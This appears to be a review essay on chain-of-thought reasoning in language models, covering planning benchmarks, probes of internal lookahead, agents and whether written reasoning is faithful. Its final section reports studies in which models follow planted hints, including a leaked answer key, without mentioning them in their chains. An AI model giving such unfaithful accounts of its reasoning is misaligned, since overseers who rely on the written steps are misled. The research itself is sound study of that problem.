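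If most tokens carry out the next small step, a few uncertain ones may decide whether a chain succeeds. Xu and colleagues tested this by using the model's uncertainty to predict which answers would be right. They scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For Qwen3-32B, a standard measure of uncertainty scored 0.72 when averaged over the whole chain. It scored 0.78 when it used only the 100 least certain tokens, although the chains averaged more than 7,000 tokens.

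### Signs of planning before the first word

Probes of ordinary responses suggest that models look further ahead. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, read the internal states of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters after the prompt but before the first word of the response. From these states, probes could predict the length of the response and the number of steps in a mathematical solution. They also predicted, better than chance, which of four animals would appear in a story and which option the model would choose after explaining its reasoning.

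Probes trained on one set of questions still worked on another, for example on competition mathematics after training on GSM8K. Within each model family, larger models gave stronger signals. The models themselves had little access to this information, since they were poor at estimating the length of their own responses when asked.

A successful prediction does not prove that the model has a plan. Dong and colleagues had the models always write the most probable token, so the prompt determined the whole response, and every feature of the response was in principle predictable from it. Harder problems usually need more steps, so a probe that detects difficulty can predict the number of steps even if the model has not chosen any of them. Xu and colleagues found the same weakness in their own length predictions for parity. The story animals are harder to explain this way, though the opening of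 a story may make one animal more likely than the others.

Probing accuracy was high at the start of a response, lower in the middle and high again near the end. Dong and colleagues take this to mean that the model begins with an overview, concentrates on local wording and then returns to the larger plan. But they trained the probes on states from the end of the prompt, so the dip could also mean that the model stores the same information differently while it is writing.

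Changing the internal state is a better test, because it shows whether the model uses the information. Researchers did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, as it wrote rhyming couplets. In one poem, an internal feature for "rabbit" was active at the end of the first line, before the model began the second. That feature made words of comparison such as "like" more probable, and these led up to "rabbit" as the last word. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model worded the line differently to end with another rhyme, "habit".

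The researchers also inserted "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word in 25 other poems, and the line ended with that word 70% of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light," the model originally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" inserted, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The model changed the whole line to reach the new ending, even though "green" doesn't rhyme with "light".

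This is good evidence that the model chose a word in advance and wrote towards it, although only over one line. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence from Claude 3.5 Haiku as qualitative and proposes much simpler ways of measuring such planning in rhymes and in answers to questions.

### Written lookahead in a simple game

A model can also write out its lookahead, for example by considering an opponent's reply to a move. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) used reinforcement learning to train three small models to play tic-tac-toe. The game has only 5,478 possible positions, so a program can work out the best moves in every one. The strongest model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, chose a best move in 8.0% of positions before training and about 76% afterwards.

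Some of its chains contained explicit lookahead. In this position, it is O's turn:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | O | O | X |
| Middle | X | X | Empty |
| Bottom | Empty | O | X |

The model wrote that O should take the empty square in the middle row, that X would then have to block in the centre, and that O could force a win. But X already occupies the centre, and O cannot win, because X can complete a line in either of the two empty squares and O can block only one. The model also miscounted the pieces.

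Nagar and Tan point out that the move was nevertheless optimal. This is weak evidence of good hidden reasoning, because both legal moves lose equally quickly and so are both optimal. In their second example, the chain describes a board with six empty squares as having only one. The model again chose an optimal move, but four of the six squares lead to a draw with best play, so a random choice would probably have been optimal too.

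In another of their positions, X had the left and right squares of the middle row, and the centre was the only best move because it completed that row. The model chose the centre but wrongly explained that it would complete a diagonal, which O was already blocking. These are individual examples, so they do not show how often the model gives a false reason for a correct move.

Measurements over many positions are also evidence against the idea that the model actually searches. A player who looked ahead would choose the equivalent move on a rotated or mirrored board. When each board had only one best move, the model chose equivalent moves in only about 60% of pairs of original and transformed boards. Nagar and Tan also probed the model for strategic facts, such as whether the player had to block or could force a win. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probe scored 0.686 before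 training and 0.684 afterwards, even though the model played much better after training. Even before training, probing perfectly identified facts that are obvious from the prompt, such as whose turn it is.

The researchers then took pairs of boards that differed in the position of one piece and had different best moves, and copied the model's internal states from the first board to the second. Doing this in layer 25 of 28 made the model choose the first board's best move in 66 of 100 cases, compared with 10 without the change. It had no effect in the three earlier layers they tried. The model seems to have settled on its move only in the last layers, just before writing it.

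However, Nagar and Tan probed for strategic facts only in the states at the end of the prompt, so they would have missed any lookahead that a model built up while writing its chain. All the results also come from tiny models playing one simple game, so they are a poor guide to how a large reasoning model plays a harder one.

### How far the findings agree

The rhyme and parity results seem to contradict each other because the tasks demand different kinds of lookahead. Finding a word that rhymes with "light" takes one step from the text so far, and the model can write towards that word without having settled the exact words in between. The answer to a parity question depends on every digit, and the models in these tests could not combine the digits without writing down the counts. Xu and colleagues reconcile the earlier findings similarly, arguing that a model can anticipate an answer it can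 reach by recognising a pattern, but has to work through a problem with many dependent steps.

Some disagreement remains, because Dong and colleagues could predict the number of steps in a solution, while Xu and colleagues could seldom predict the length of a chain. The models may explain part of the difference, since a chat model's solution to a school problem is short and regular, while a reasoning model's chain can contain failed attempts that are hard to foresee. Dong and colleagues' probes may also have mainly detected how hard the question was. Testing the probes on questions of equal difficulty and length would help decide between these explanations.

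The path-star results suggest that a model's short horizon comes partly from its training. GPT-2 Large could work out a whole path before writing its first node, but only when training gave it no easier way to predict the rest. The model's fixed number of layers still limits how many dependent look-ups it can make before each token, though that limit may be less severe in newer and larger models.

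Whether a model can choose a good move before writing then depends largely on how many dependent steps separate the move from its consequences. In the three-block Blocksworld problem, the inference is short enough that a model might choose the right first move without writing anything. In a problem with dozens of moves, the effect of an early choice may not appear until much later, and a model that looks only a few steps ahead would have to write out the consequences to choose well.

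## Results on planning problems

Planning problems test whether writing out steps helps a model choose its actions, which math word problems barely test. A program can generate new problems of any size, so a model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training, and another program can check every action in the resulting plan. In block-stacking problems, researchers can add blocks one at a time to find where a method stops working. They cannot do this with a fixed set such as GSM8K, where most problems take two to four steps.

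### Five prompts for stacking blocks

In "Chain of Thoughtlessness?", Stechly and colleagues tested whether a prompt can teach a model a planning procedure. They compared five chain-of-thought prompts for Blocksworld, from the most general to the narrowest:

| Prompt | What it contains | Problems it should cover |
|---|---|---|
| Cue | "Let's think step by step" | Any |
| Proof | Examples that give the state before each action, why the rules allow it, and the state afterwards | Any formally described planning problem |
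| Blocksworld algorithm | Examples that put every block on the table and then build the required towers | All of Blocksworld |
| Stacking | Examples that build one tower from blocks on the table | Only problems of that type |
| Alphabetical stacking | The same, with the blocks always in alphabetical order | Only towers such as A, AB or ABC |

The Blocksworld algorithm needs no search and always reaches the goal, with a plan at most twice as long as the shortest one. A model that had learned it from the examples could therefore solve problems of any size if it carried out the steps correctly.

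The main comparison used 261 problems in which 3 to 20 blocks start on the table and must form one tower. These problems require almost no decisions, because the solver only has to find the bottom block and add the others in the order the goal gives. A tower of n blocks therefore takes 2(n − 1) actions, or 38 for 20 blocks. The stacking examples showed towers of only two and three blocks.

| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
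|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering, no examples | 3.8% | 19.1% | 10.0% |
| Cue | 5.0% | 21.0% | 10.3% |
| Direct answering, general Blocksworld examples | 6.1% | 13.7% | 16.4% |
| Proof | 6.9% | 15.3% | 4.6% |
| Blocksworld algorithm | 51.3% | 37.1% | 37.1% |
| Direct answering, stacking examples | 8.8% | 18.0% | 15.7% |
| Stacking | 59.3% | 40.6% | 24.5% |

With the cue, GPT-4 solved only three more problems than without it. The proof prompt, which had produced GPT-4's plan for the three-block problem, hardly helped either. Claude 3 Opus did much worse with it than with examples that had no steps. Only the prompts that demonstrated a procedure helped much.

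Even then, accuracy fell quickly as the towers grew taller than those in the examples. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the models were matching patterns and had not learned the procedure. The models did well only with alphabetical towers, where they just had to add the next letter each time.

Their claim about generality is weaker. They write that only the narrowest prompt comes anywhere near the full improvement, but GPT-4 got most of it from the general Blocksworld algorithm:

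$$\frac{51.3 - 3.8}{59.3 - 3.8} \approx 0.86$$

Claude 3 Opus did better with the general algorithm than with the stacking prompt. The models could apply a demonstrated procedure to a simpler type of problem but had trouble applying it to larger problems.

Self-consistency, which takes a vote over several chains, did not reliably improve scores. With five chains per problem, GPT-4 Turbo's score on the stacking prompt fell from 40.6% to 24.5%, while Claude 3 Opus's rose slightly to 26.4%. For most problems, the models produced five different plans, so the vote was usually a random choice among them.

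### Coins, letters and brackets

Stechly and colleagues then took tasks on which chain-of-thought prompting had done well in 2022 and made them longer. They tested GPT-4 Turbo on these versions:

| Task | Direct answering | Cue | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track a coin through 1 to 28 possible flips | 56.4% | 95.7% | 98.9% |
| Join the last letters of 1 to 20 words | 10.0% | 52.5% | 51.1% |
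| Join the last vowels | 5.8% | Not tested | 27.0% |
| Join the first letter of word 1, the second of word 2, and so on | 1.8% | Not tested | 26.0% |
| Simplify an expression with 1 to 29 operations | 24.1% | 56.1% | 50.4% |
| The same, with a note that every result is a single digit | 45.6% | 42.8% | 69.3% |

Accuracy held up well on longer problems only in the coin task. With worked examples, GPT-4 Turbo made no mistakes on problems with up to four possible flips, and its accuracy stayed above 90% until there were about 30. In the last-letter task, accuracy on long lists of words fell back to the level of direct answering, although the responses still tended to contain the right letters in the wrong order or number. The researchers think this shows that the examples changed the form of the output more than the method used to produce it. Worked examples with incorrect reasoning were almost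 as effective as correct ones, giving 96.8% accuracy on the coin task and 48.2% on the last-letter task.

The researchers designed the arithmetic task to find out why long chains fail. One of its expressions is 3 / (9 − (5 + 1)), which simplifies to 3 / (9 − 6), then 3 / 3, then 1. Every intermediate result lies between 1 and 9, so only 118 different operations can occur. The researchers tested five models on all 118 operations, and every model got them all right. GPT-4 Turbo still failed on longer expressions, so mistakes in the individual operations could not explain its failures.

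Stechly and colleagues conclude that the cause is the model's failure to learn the algorithm from the examples, rather than accumulating errors. The test does not fully establish this, because the model also has to find the innermost brackets and copy the rest of the expression at every step. If it made a copying mistake in 2% of the steps, it would get only 0.98²⁹, or about 56%, of the longest expressions right, even with perfect arithmetic.

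### Partial credit for plans

Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2024), in *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*, object that all-or-nothing scoring hides gradual improvement, because a plan with one illegal action at the end gets the same score as a meaningless one. They also measured whether plans were executable, meaning that the rules allow every action, whether or not the plan reaches the goal. In the three-block problem, stacking B on C and then A on B is executable, though it builds the wrong tower.

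Researchers trained language models on problems with plans of 3 to 16 actions and tested them on plans of 17 to 32 actions, on unfamiliar kinds of problem and on problems with disguised names. In one version, the models learned to repeat the goal and count the remaining actions before each step. In another, they learned to write out each action's preconditions and effects. Written steps like these made plans more likely to be executable but did not directly increase the share of valid plans.

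Reinforcement learning with partial credit raised validity by 7% and executability by 9% on the longer problems. A valid plan earned a reward of 1. An invalid plan earned a fraction based on the longest unbroken run of actions it shared with a correct plan. For example, if the correct plan was ABCDEFG and the model wrote ABBCEFG, the longest shared run was EFG, so the reward was 3/7.

These models had been trained to write their steps, so the study does not measure what a prompt alone can do. Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, compared prompts on 50 tasks. Besides Blocksworld, the tasks included delivering packages, assigning traffic to computer servers and placing patients in hospital beds. They deliberately chose four models without reasoning training. On the 40 tasks that had a solution,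 the results were:

| Model | Valid, direct | Valid, cue | Executable, direct | Executable, cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 12.5% | 27.5% | 12.5% | 32.5% |
| GPT-4o | 57.5% | 77.5% | 62.5% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0% | 22.5% | 45.0% | 27.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45.0% | 62.5% | 47.5% | 65.0% |

The cue raised the share of valid plans by 15 to 20 percentage points for three of the four models, a much larger gain than in the stacking study. Executability rose by similar amounts, so all-or-nothing scoring would not have hidden much progress here. But the study used only 40 tasks, and none of the gains remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Average success varied more across models (17% to 61%) than across prompting methods (28% to 48%).

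More elaborate prompting did not do better. Asking for a list of subgoals before the plan gave about the same results as the cue for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. A version of Tree of Thoughts that kept two branches used about 22 times as many tokens as direct answering, and GPT-4o solved only 42.5% of the tasks with it.

Of the failed plans, 89% contained an action that the rules did not allow, and few were executable plans that missed the goal. This differs from PrOntoQA, where the first mistake was most often a valid step in a useless direction. In the planning tasks, the models mainly lost track of the state, a problem that written steps could plausibly reduce. This measure does not separate the two faults, so some plans with illegal actions may also have been heading in the wrong direction.

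### What changed with o1

The models improved much more with reasoning training than with any general prompt. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, tested o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's first reasoning model, within a week of its release. They used PlanBench, a collection of planning tests that Valmeekam and Kambhampati had helped to develop in 2022. It includes 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, and the same 600 problems with misleading names for the actions and objects. The disguised version has the same logical structure, but a model cannot use what it has read about stacking blocks. These are the results without worked examples:

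| Solver | Blocksworld | Disguised version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.6% | 0.8% |
| o1-mini | 56.6% | 19.1% |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% |
| Fast Downward | 100% | 100% |

Adding a worked example did not reliably help the ordinary models. Llama 3.1 405B solved 62.6% of the undisguised version without an example and 47.3% with one. GPT-4 solved only 10% of the disguised problems even when given a key for translating the disguised names back into blocks.

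Fast Downward, a classical planner that finds plans by conventional search, took about a quarter of a second per problem on a personal computer, while o1-preview took 40 seconds on the ordinary version. Solving 100 problems cost $42.12 with o1-preview and $0.65 with GPT-4o.

The improvement did not extend to much larger problems. On 110 problems with 6 to 20 blocks that needed at least 20 actions, o1-preview solved 23.6%, and most of those needed fewer than 28 actions. It also often failed to recognise impossible goals. Of 100 problems with no solution, it correctly identified 27 as unsolvable and produced a full plan for 54.

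*Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), a follow-up study of the o1 models, argues that reasoning models can replace ordinary ones in generating proposals for LLM-Modulo, and that the outside checker further improves their results.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

The failure on larger problems became the subject of a public dispute in June 2025, when researchers at Apple published a study of four puzzles. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a stack of disks has to move to another of three pegs, one disk at a time, with no disk ever on top of a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution has

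$$2^n - 1$$

moves, or 31 for 5 disks, 255 for 8 and 1,023 for 10.

On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models while using fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on moderately hard puzzles, and both kinds of model solved almost none of the hardest ones. To the researchers' surprise, a reasoning model began to write fewer thinking tokens as puzzles approached the size at which it failed, even though it was well under its token limit. They were also surprised that giving the models a correct algorithm made no clear difference, since the models then only had to carry it out.

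Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the design of the tests. The most serious error concerned a river-crossing puzzle, in which pairs of actors and agents share a small boat and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is present. The puzzle has no solution when the boat holds three people and there are six or more pairs, so the researchers had marked models wrong for failing to solve it. Lawsen also argued that models cut long Tower of Hanoi solutions short to save space, and quoted one model's output that gave this reason. When Lawsen asked several models for a program to print the solution for 15 disks, they nearly always wrote a correct one, though there were only a few trials.

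Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible puzzles in a revised version and pointed out that the models had already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. The argument that the models ran out of space is harder to defend. At Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens per move, a 10-disk solution needs about 10,000 tokens, and the models could write 64,000. When they failed on 8 disks, their first illegal move typically came around move 40, long before they would have reached that limit.

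Writing a program is also a different task from listing the moves. The standard program for the Tower of Hanoi is a few lines long and very common, so a model can reproduce it without being able to keep track of hundreds of moves. Writing the program does show that the models knew a procedure for solving the puzzle, and that their difficulty was in carrying it out.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the argument about length by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. The model still began to fail at around 8 disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, often making legal moves back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

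On solvable river crossings, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and room for four in the boat, which can take about 200 moves, but had much more trouble with four or five pairs and room for three. The number of moves was therefore a poor measure of difficulty. The same pattern of crossings works repeatedly with a larger boat, while a small boat leaves very few safe choices.

Small errors in carrying out the moves could explain much of the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) gave models a simple rule for every move. For example, move 6 is 110 in binary, and the last 1 is in the second place from the right, so the second-smallest disk moves. Accuracy still collapsed on long sequences, in a way that fitted a model of small random errors adding up.

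Each extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the number of moves, so a constant error rate per move can look like a sudden loss of ability. A solver that gets each move right 99% of the time completes the 31 moves for 5 disks with probability 0.99³¹, or 73%. The probability falls to 28% for 7 disks and 0.6% for 9.

A constant error rate does not explain everything, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 5 disks almost every time. If its chance was 95%, the same error rate would give it about 66% on 8 disks:

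$$0.95^{255/31} \approx 0.66$$

The reasoning models' accuracy was already collapsing at 7 or 8 disks, so their errors probably became more frequent as disks were added. Shojaee and colleagues also found that Claude sometimes made its first mistake earlier with 12 disks than with 10.

Newer models can handle harder puzzles before they fail. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine kinds of puzzle at increasing levels of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro reached level 5 or 6 on most of them before its results got worse, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically failed between levels 1 and 3 on the more demanding ones. The models reached the highest levels on puzzles with a repeating structure, such as the Tower of Hanoi.

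### Frontier models against classical planners

The strongest models have since caught up with classical planners on some difficult problems. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 360 new problems of eight kinds used in a 2023 planning competition. Some of the Blocksworld problems had hundreds of blocks, compared with at most five in the standard PlanBench set. The language models received a formal description of each problem, two examples from other kinds of problem and a list of common mistakes, but could not use tools. Each classical planner had 30 minutes per problem on an ordinary processor.

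| Solver | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more problems than either DecStar or Scorpion Maidu, which had both won parts of the 2023 competition. Some of the models' valid plans had more than 200 actions, and one by GPT-5 had 1,729. Writing such a plan without a mistake is far beyond the limits that o1-preview and the Apple study's models had reached.

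The results varied widely between kinds of problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 problems in which a worker collects spanners and tightens nuts, while the best planner solved 38. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 16 of the 45 problems about planetary rovers, while LAMA solved 34. The models did best where a plan repeats the same pattern of actions. Using the best of the three planners for each kind of problem would have solved 253 problems in total, slightly more than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but nobody would know in advance which planner to choose.

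Random names made less difference to the newer models. Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised four of the eight kinds of problem from their structure alone, so it may have used what it learned about them in training. But with random names it solved only seven fewer problems across those four kinds, and also seven fewer across the four it never recognised. Recognition therefore does not seem to explain why it did so well with random names.

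In its written reasoning for Blocksworld problems, Gemini often put all the blocks on the table and then built the required towers. Stechly and colleagues had demonstrated the same algorithm in their 2024 prompt, but the models they tested failed on tall towers. Two years later, Gemini, a trained reasoning model, chose the algorithm without a demonstration and carried it out on much larger problems. Because the algorithm avoids most of the search, success in Blocksworld is better evidence that a model can follow a procedure reliably than that it can look ahead.

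The comparison has two other limits. It counted any valid plan as a success, but classical planners are still far ahead at finding the shortest one, according to Corrêa and colleagues. The models also used vastly more computation, while the planners often finished within seconds.

### Following moves and seeing what is reachable

Some parts of planning seem to benefit less from written steps. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers to 1,040 questions about planning problems. Some questions were about single moves, such as which actions the rules allow or what state an action leads to. Others were about the whole problem, such as whether a fact can ever become true or which facts are landmarks, facts that every valid plan must make true at some point. In the three-block problem, "A is clear" is a landmark because the hand cannot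 pick up A until B is off it.

The researchers compared statistical models of the answers and found that two abilities explained them better than one. In the preferred model, the probability of a right answer is a product:

$$p = \sigma(\theta_1 - b_1)\,\sigma(\theta_2 - b_2), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Here θ₁ is the ability to follow single moves, θ₂ is the ability to reason about what is reachable, and b₁ and b₂ are the question's difficulty on each. Because the two factors are multiplied, strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in the other. If the factors are 0.9 and 0.3, the chance of a right answer is 27%, and raising the first to 0.99 increases it only to about 30%.

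Larger models and written steps improved the ability to follow moves but had little effect on reasoning about reachability. The researchers also gave the models files in which to record unexplored states, visited states and dead ends, as a search program would. Seven of the eight models that could use the files did no better with them than with a chain of thought. Prompts that explicitly asked for reasoning about landmarks and reachability helped most of the Qwen models but made all three Gemma models worse.

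These findings come from models with at most 27 billion parameters, so they may not apply to the largest models. The chain-of-thought condition also combined worked examples with the models' built-in thinking mode, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of training.

Long plans may be difficult largely because of memory. Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026), in *Planning with Transformers*, trained small transformers from scratch to carry out one step of a planning procedure at a time. An outside program stored the instructions and gave the transformer only the one it needed next, so it never had to locate the current step in a long text. The transformers solved over 99% of new Blocksworld problems. Another version, which stored its instructions in a stack, solved the Tower of Hanoi with up to 20 disks. The 20-disk puzzle takes more than a million moves.

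The training examples broke a known algorithm into steps, so the transformers did not have to discover a method. For Blocksworld, the algorithm was again to put every block on the table first. But the result suggests that a transformer can execute a very long plan if it does not have to reread everything it has written.

### Agents, tools and longer tasks

Many current systems do not have to write a whole plan in advance because they work as agents, which are models that use tools such as a code editor and read each result before choosing the next step. *PlanBench-XL* (2026) tested agents that had to find and combine the right tools from a very large collection. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 77.1% of the tasks, GPT-5.4 completed 51.9%, and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini completed 3.1%.

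Tools can remove the need for a long chain. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) asked models to recover a hidden logical formula one term at a time. Each step depends on all the earlier ones, although this is not a planning task. Without tools, the models became much less likely to find the next term as the formula grew. This did not happen when the models could write and run code, because the program did the calculation.

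Models with access to feedback may not use it. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues also ran their four models as agents that could ask for the current state before any action, but the agents did so before only 7.3% of their actions. An illegal action ended the attempt. The best agent solved 40% of the solvable tasks, compared with 77.5% under the best prompt for producing the whole plan at once. The environment itself did not make the task harder, because the agents could have worked out a whole plan first and then followed it.

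Newer agents manage much longer tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure" (November 2026) that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, at which a model has a 50% chance of success. Researchers find it by timing experts on each task and estimating how the model's chance of success changes with that time, according to *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, by foxphilip. The tasks behind METR's original estimates mostly took people 8 hours or less, so it had to develop longer ones, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

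METR's 27-hour figure provides little evidence about chain-of-thought prompting, although a task that takes a person that long surely involves planning in the everyday sense. The tasks are largely in software, where an agent can run its code, read the error message and try again, so it can observe consequences that it would otherwise have to predict. The figure also reflects the combined effects of the model's training, tools and written reasoning, and METR's measurement does not compare the same agent with and without a step-by-step prompt.

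The timing of the progress suggests that it came from training. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that several measures of AI capability began to rise faster around the time the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. Its evidence comes mainly from programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works well because a program can often check the answers. Programs can also check solutions to planning problems such as Blocksworld, but they cannot check many everyday plans.

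## Whether the written steps show the reasoning

When no program can check a plan, people have to judge it from what the model wrote. In 2022, Wei and colleagues counted the written steps as an advantage of chain-of-thought prompting. They called a chain "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model" because it suggests how the model might have reached its answer and where it went wrong. They added that fully describing the computations behind an answer remained an open question.

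The idea that a chain of thought is a way to make a model interpretable has spread to fields where mistakes can do serious harm. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) found it in 16 of 42 papers on medical AI and 17 of 27 on autonomous systems.

"Interpretable" can mean several things. People can read a chain because it is in ordinary language, unlike the model's internal states. Reading it can also help them find mistakes, as when Wei and colleagues sorted the errors in LaMDA's failed chains by hand. But a chain is faithful only if it reflects what actually led the model to its answer, so it can be readable and useful without being faithful. When the tic-tac-toe model completed a row and wrote that it was completing a diagonal, a reader could see that the explanation was wrong but not how the model had chosen the square.

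### Planted hints

Researchers cannot yet read a model's whole reasoning from its internal states, so they test faithfulness indirectly. One method is to add a cue to the prompt that pushes the model towards a particular answer, then check whether the chain mentions the cue. Turpin and colleagues used this method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they attributed an answer to an expert or used worked examples whose answers followed a pattern of position. These cues systematically changed the models' answers but went unmentioned in the chains.

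The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that if two prompts differ only in their bias and lead to different answers, but neither chain of thought mentions the bias, then the written steps cannot fully explain the answers.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues tested reasoning models with six kinds of hint. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged only 25% of the hints that influenced its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

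Young repeated the test on 12 open models with 498 multiple-choice questions. To illustrate the scoring with an invented question, suppose a model must choose the planet with the shortest day from (A) Earth, (B) Jupiter, (C) Saturn and (D) Mars.

1. The model sees the question without a hint and answers B, which is correct.
2. A program picks one of the wrong options at random, in this case C.
3. The program adds a sentence before the question, stating that a Stanford professor with expertise in astronomy believes the answer is C.
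4. The model now writes that giant planets spin fast and that Saturn is the most flattened of them, and answers C.
5. The new answer differs from the old one and matches the hint, so the program counts the hint as having influenced the model.
6. Another language model reads the chain and judges whether it relies on the professor's opinion. This chain does not, so it scores 0.

The chain would have scored 1 if the model had written that it was deferring to the professor. If the model had stayed with B or switched to A, the case would not have counted at all. The faithfulness rate is

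$$\frac{\text{influenced answers whose chains acknowledge the hint}}{\text{all influenced answers}}$$

Over all 12 models, this came to 7,161 of 10,276 cases, or 69.7%. It varied widely with the kind of hint:

| Hint | Influenced answers | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question contain this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
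| The grading program expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| This answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The rate also varied between models, from 39.7% to 89.9%, and had little relation to their size. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its earlier result. Young suggests its score rose because the new hints were more explicit and the judge was more lenient, and because DeepSeek may have updated the model.

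The scoring method made a large difference. A second method accepted any chain that contained certain phrases and used a panel of three models to judge the rest. For the professor hint, it gave 97.3% instead of 53.9%. The models apparently almost always mentioned the professor, but then often gave other reasons for their answer.

Readers who see only the final answer learn much less. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains showed signs of the hint, but only 28.6% of the answers that followed them did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. This gap matters because some companies do not show users the full chain. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) is about this gap.

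Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) also found unfaithful chains in response to ordinary prompts, though at fairly low rates.

### Changing the steps

Another method is to alter the chain and see whether the answer changes. If it does not, the model may have reached its answer before writing the steps. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used this method on an Anthropic model with 175 billion parameters. They used eight sets of multiple-choice questions and sampled 100 chains for each question.

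In one problem, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The question is what percentage of the population own at least four. The model correctly multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 to get 7.2%. The researchers then changed 24% to 20% in the written steps and let the model continue. It calculated 6%, which was not among the answer options, and chose 4.67%. Its answer therefore depended on the written steps, even though the question still contained the 24% figure.

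They also cut chains off after each sentence and asked for an answer at once. The last two columns of the table show roughly how often the answer changed, averaged over the places where they cut the chain or inserted a mistake:

| Questions | Accuracy without steps | Accuracy with steps | Changed when cut short | Changed after a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| Logic | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
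| MMLU | 68% | 71% | 12% | 21% |
| Completing everyday texts | 71% | 66% | 12% | 23% |
| Elementary science | 82% | 84% | 7% | 15% |
| Easier school science | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

The model relied on its written steps most when it did badly without them. On the easier science questions, it usually gave the same answer whatever the steps contained. On the logic questions, the steps often changed the answer, even though they raised accuracy by only one point.

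Lanham and colleagues also had a model reword the beginning of each chain without seeing the question. Accuracy stayed almost the same, so the chain's benefit did not depend on its exact wording.

Larger models depended less on their chains. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after writing steps more often than the one with 175 billion. On addition problems, dependence fell as models got larger and as the sums got easier. This does not necessarily mean that the chains of capable models are less faithful to their reasoning, because a model that can already answer correctly without the steps is less likely to change its answer after writing them. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* tests the measure on other models and takes its title from this problem.

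These tests measure whether the model uses its chain, which is related to faithfulness but not the same thing. A model may compute the answer before writing the chain, and the chain may still correctly describe how the answer follows. A model may also rely on every written step but leave out something that influenced those steps. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent way to determine the model's real reasoning.

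### Incomplete chains

The planet example shows how a model can use its chain and still leave out a hint. The professor's opinion might lead the model to write about Saturn's flattened shape, and that argument might then lead it to answer Saturn. The chain would be part of the cause of the answer, but it would not mention the professor's opinion.

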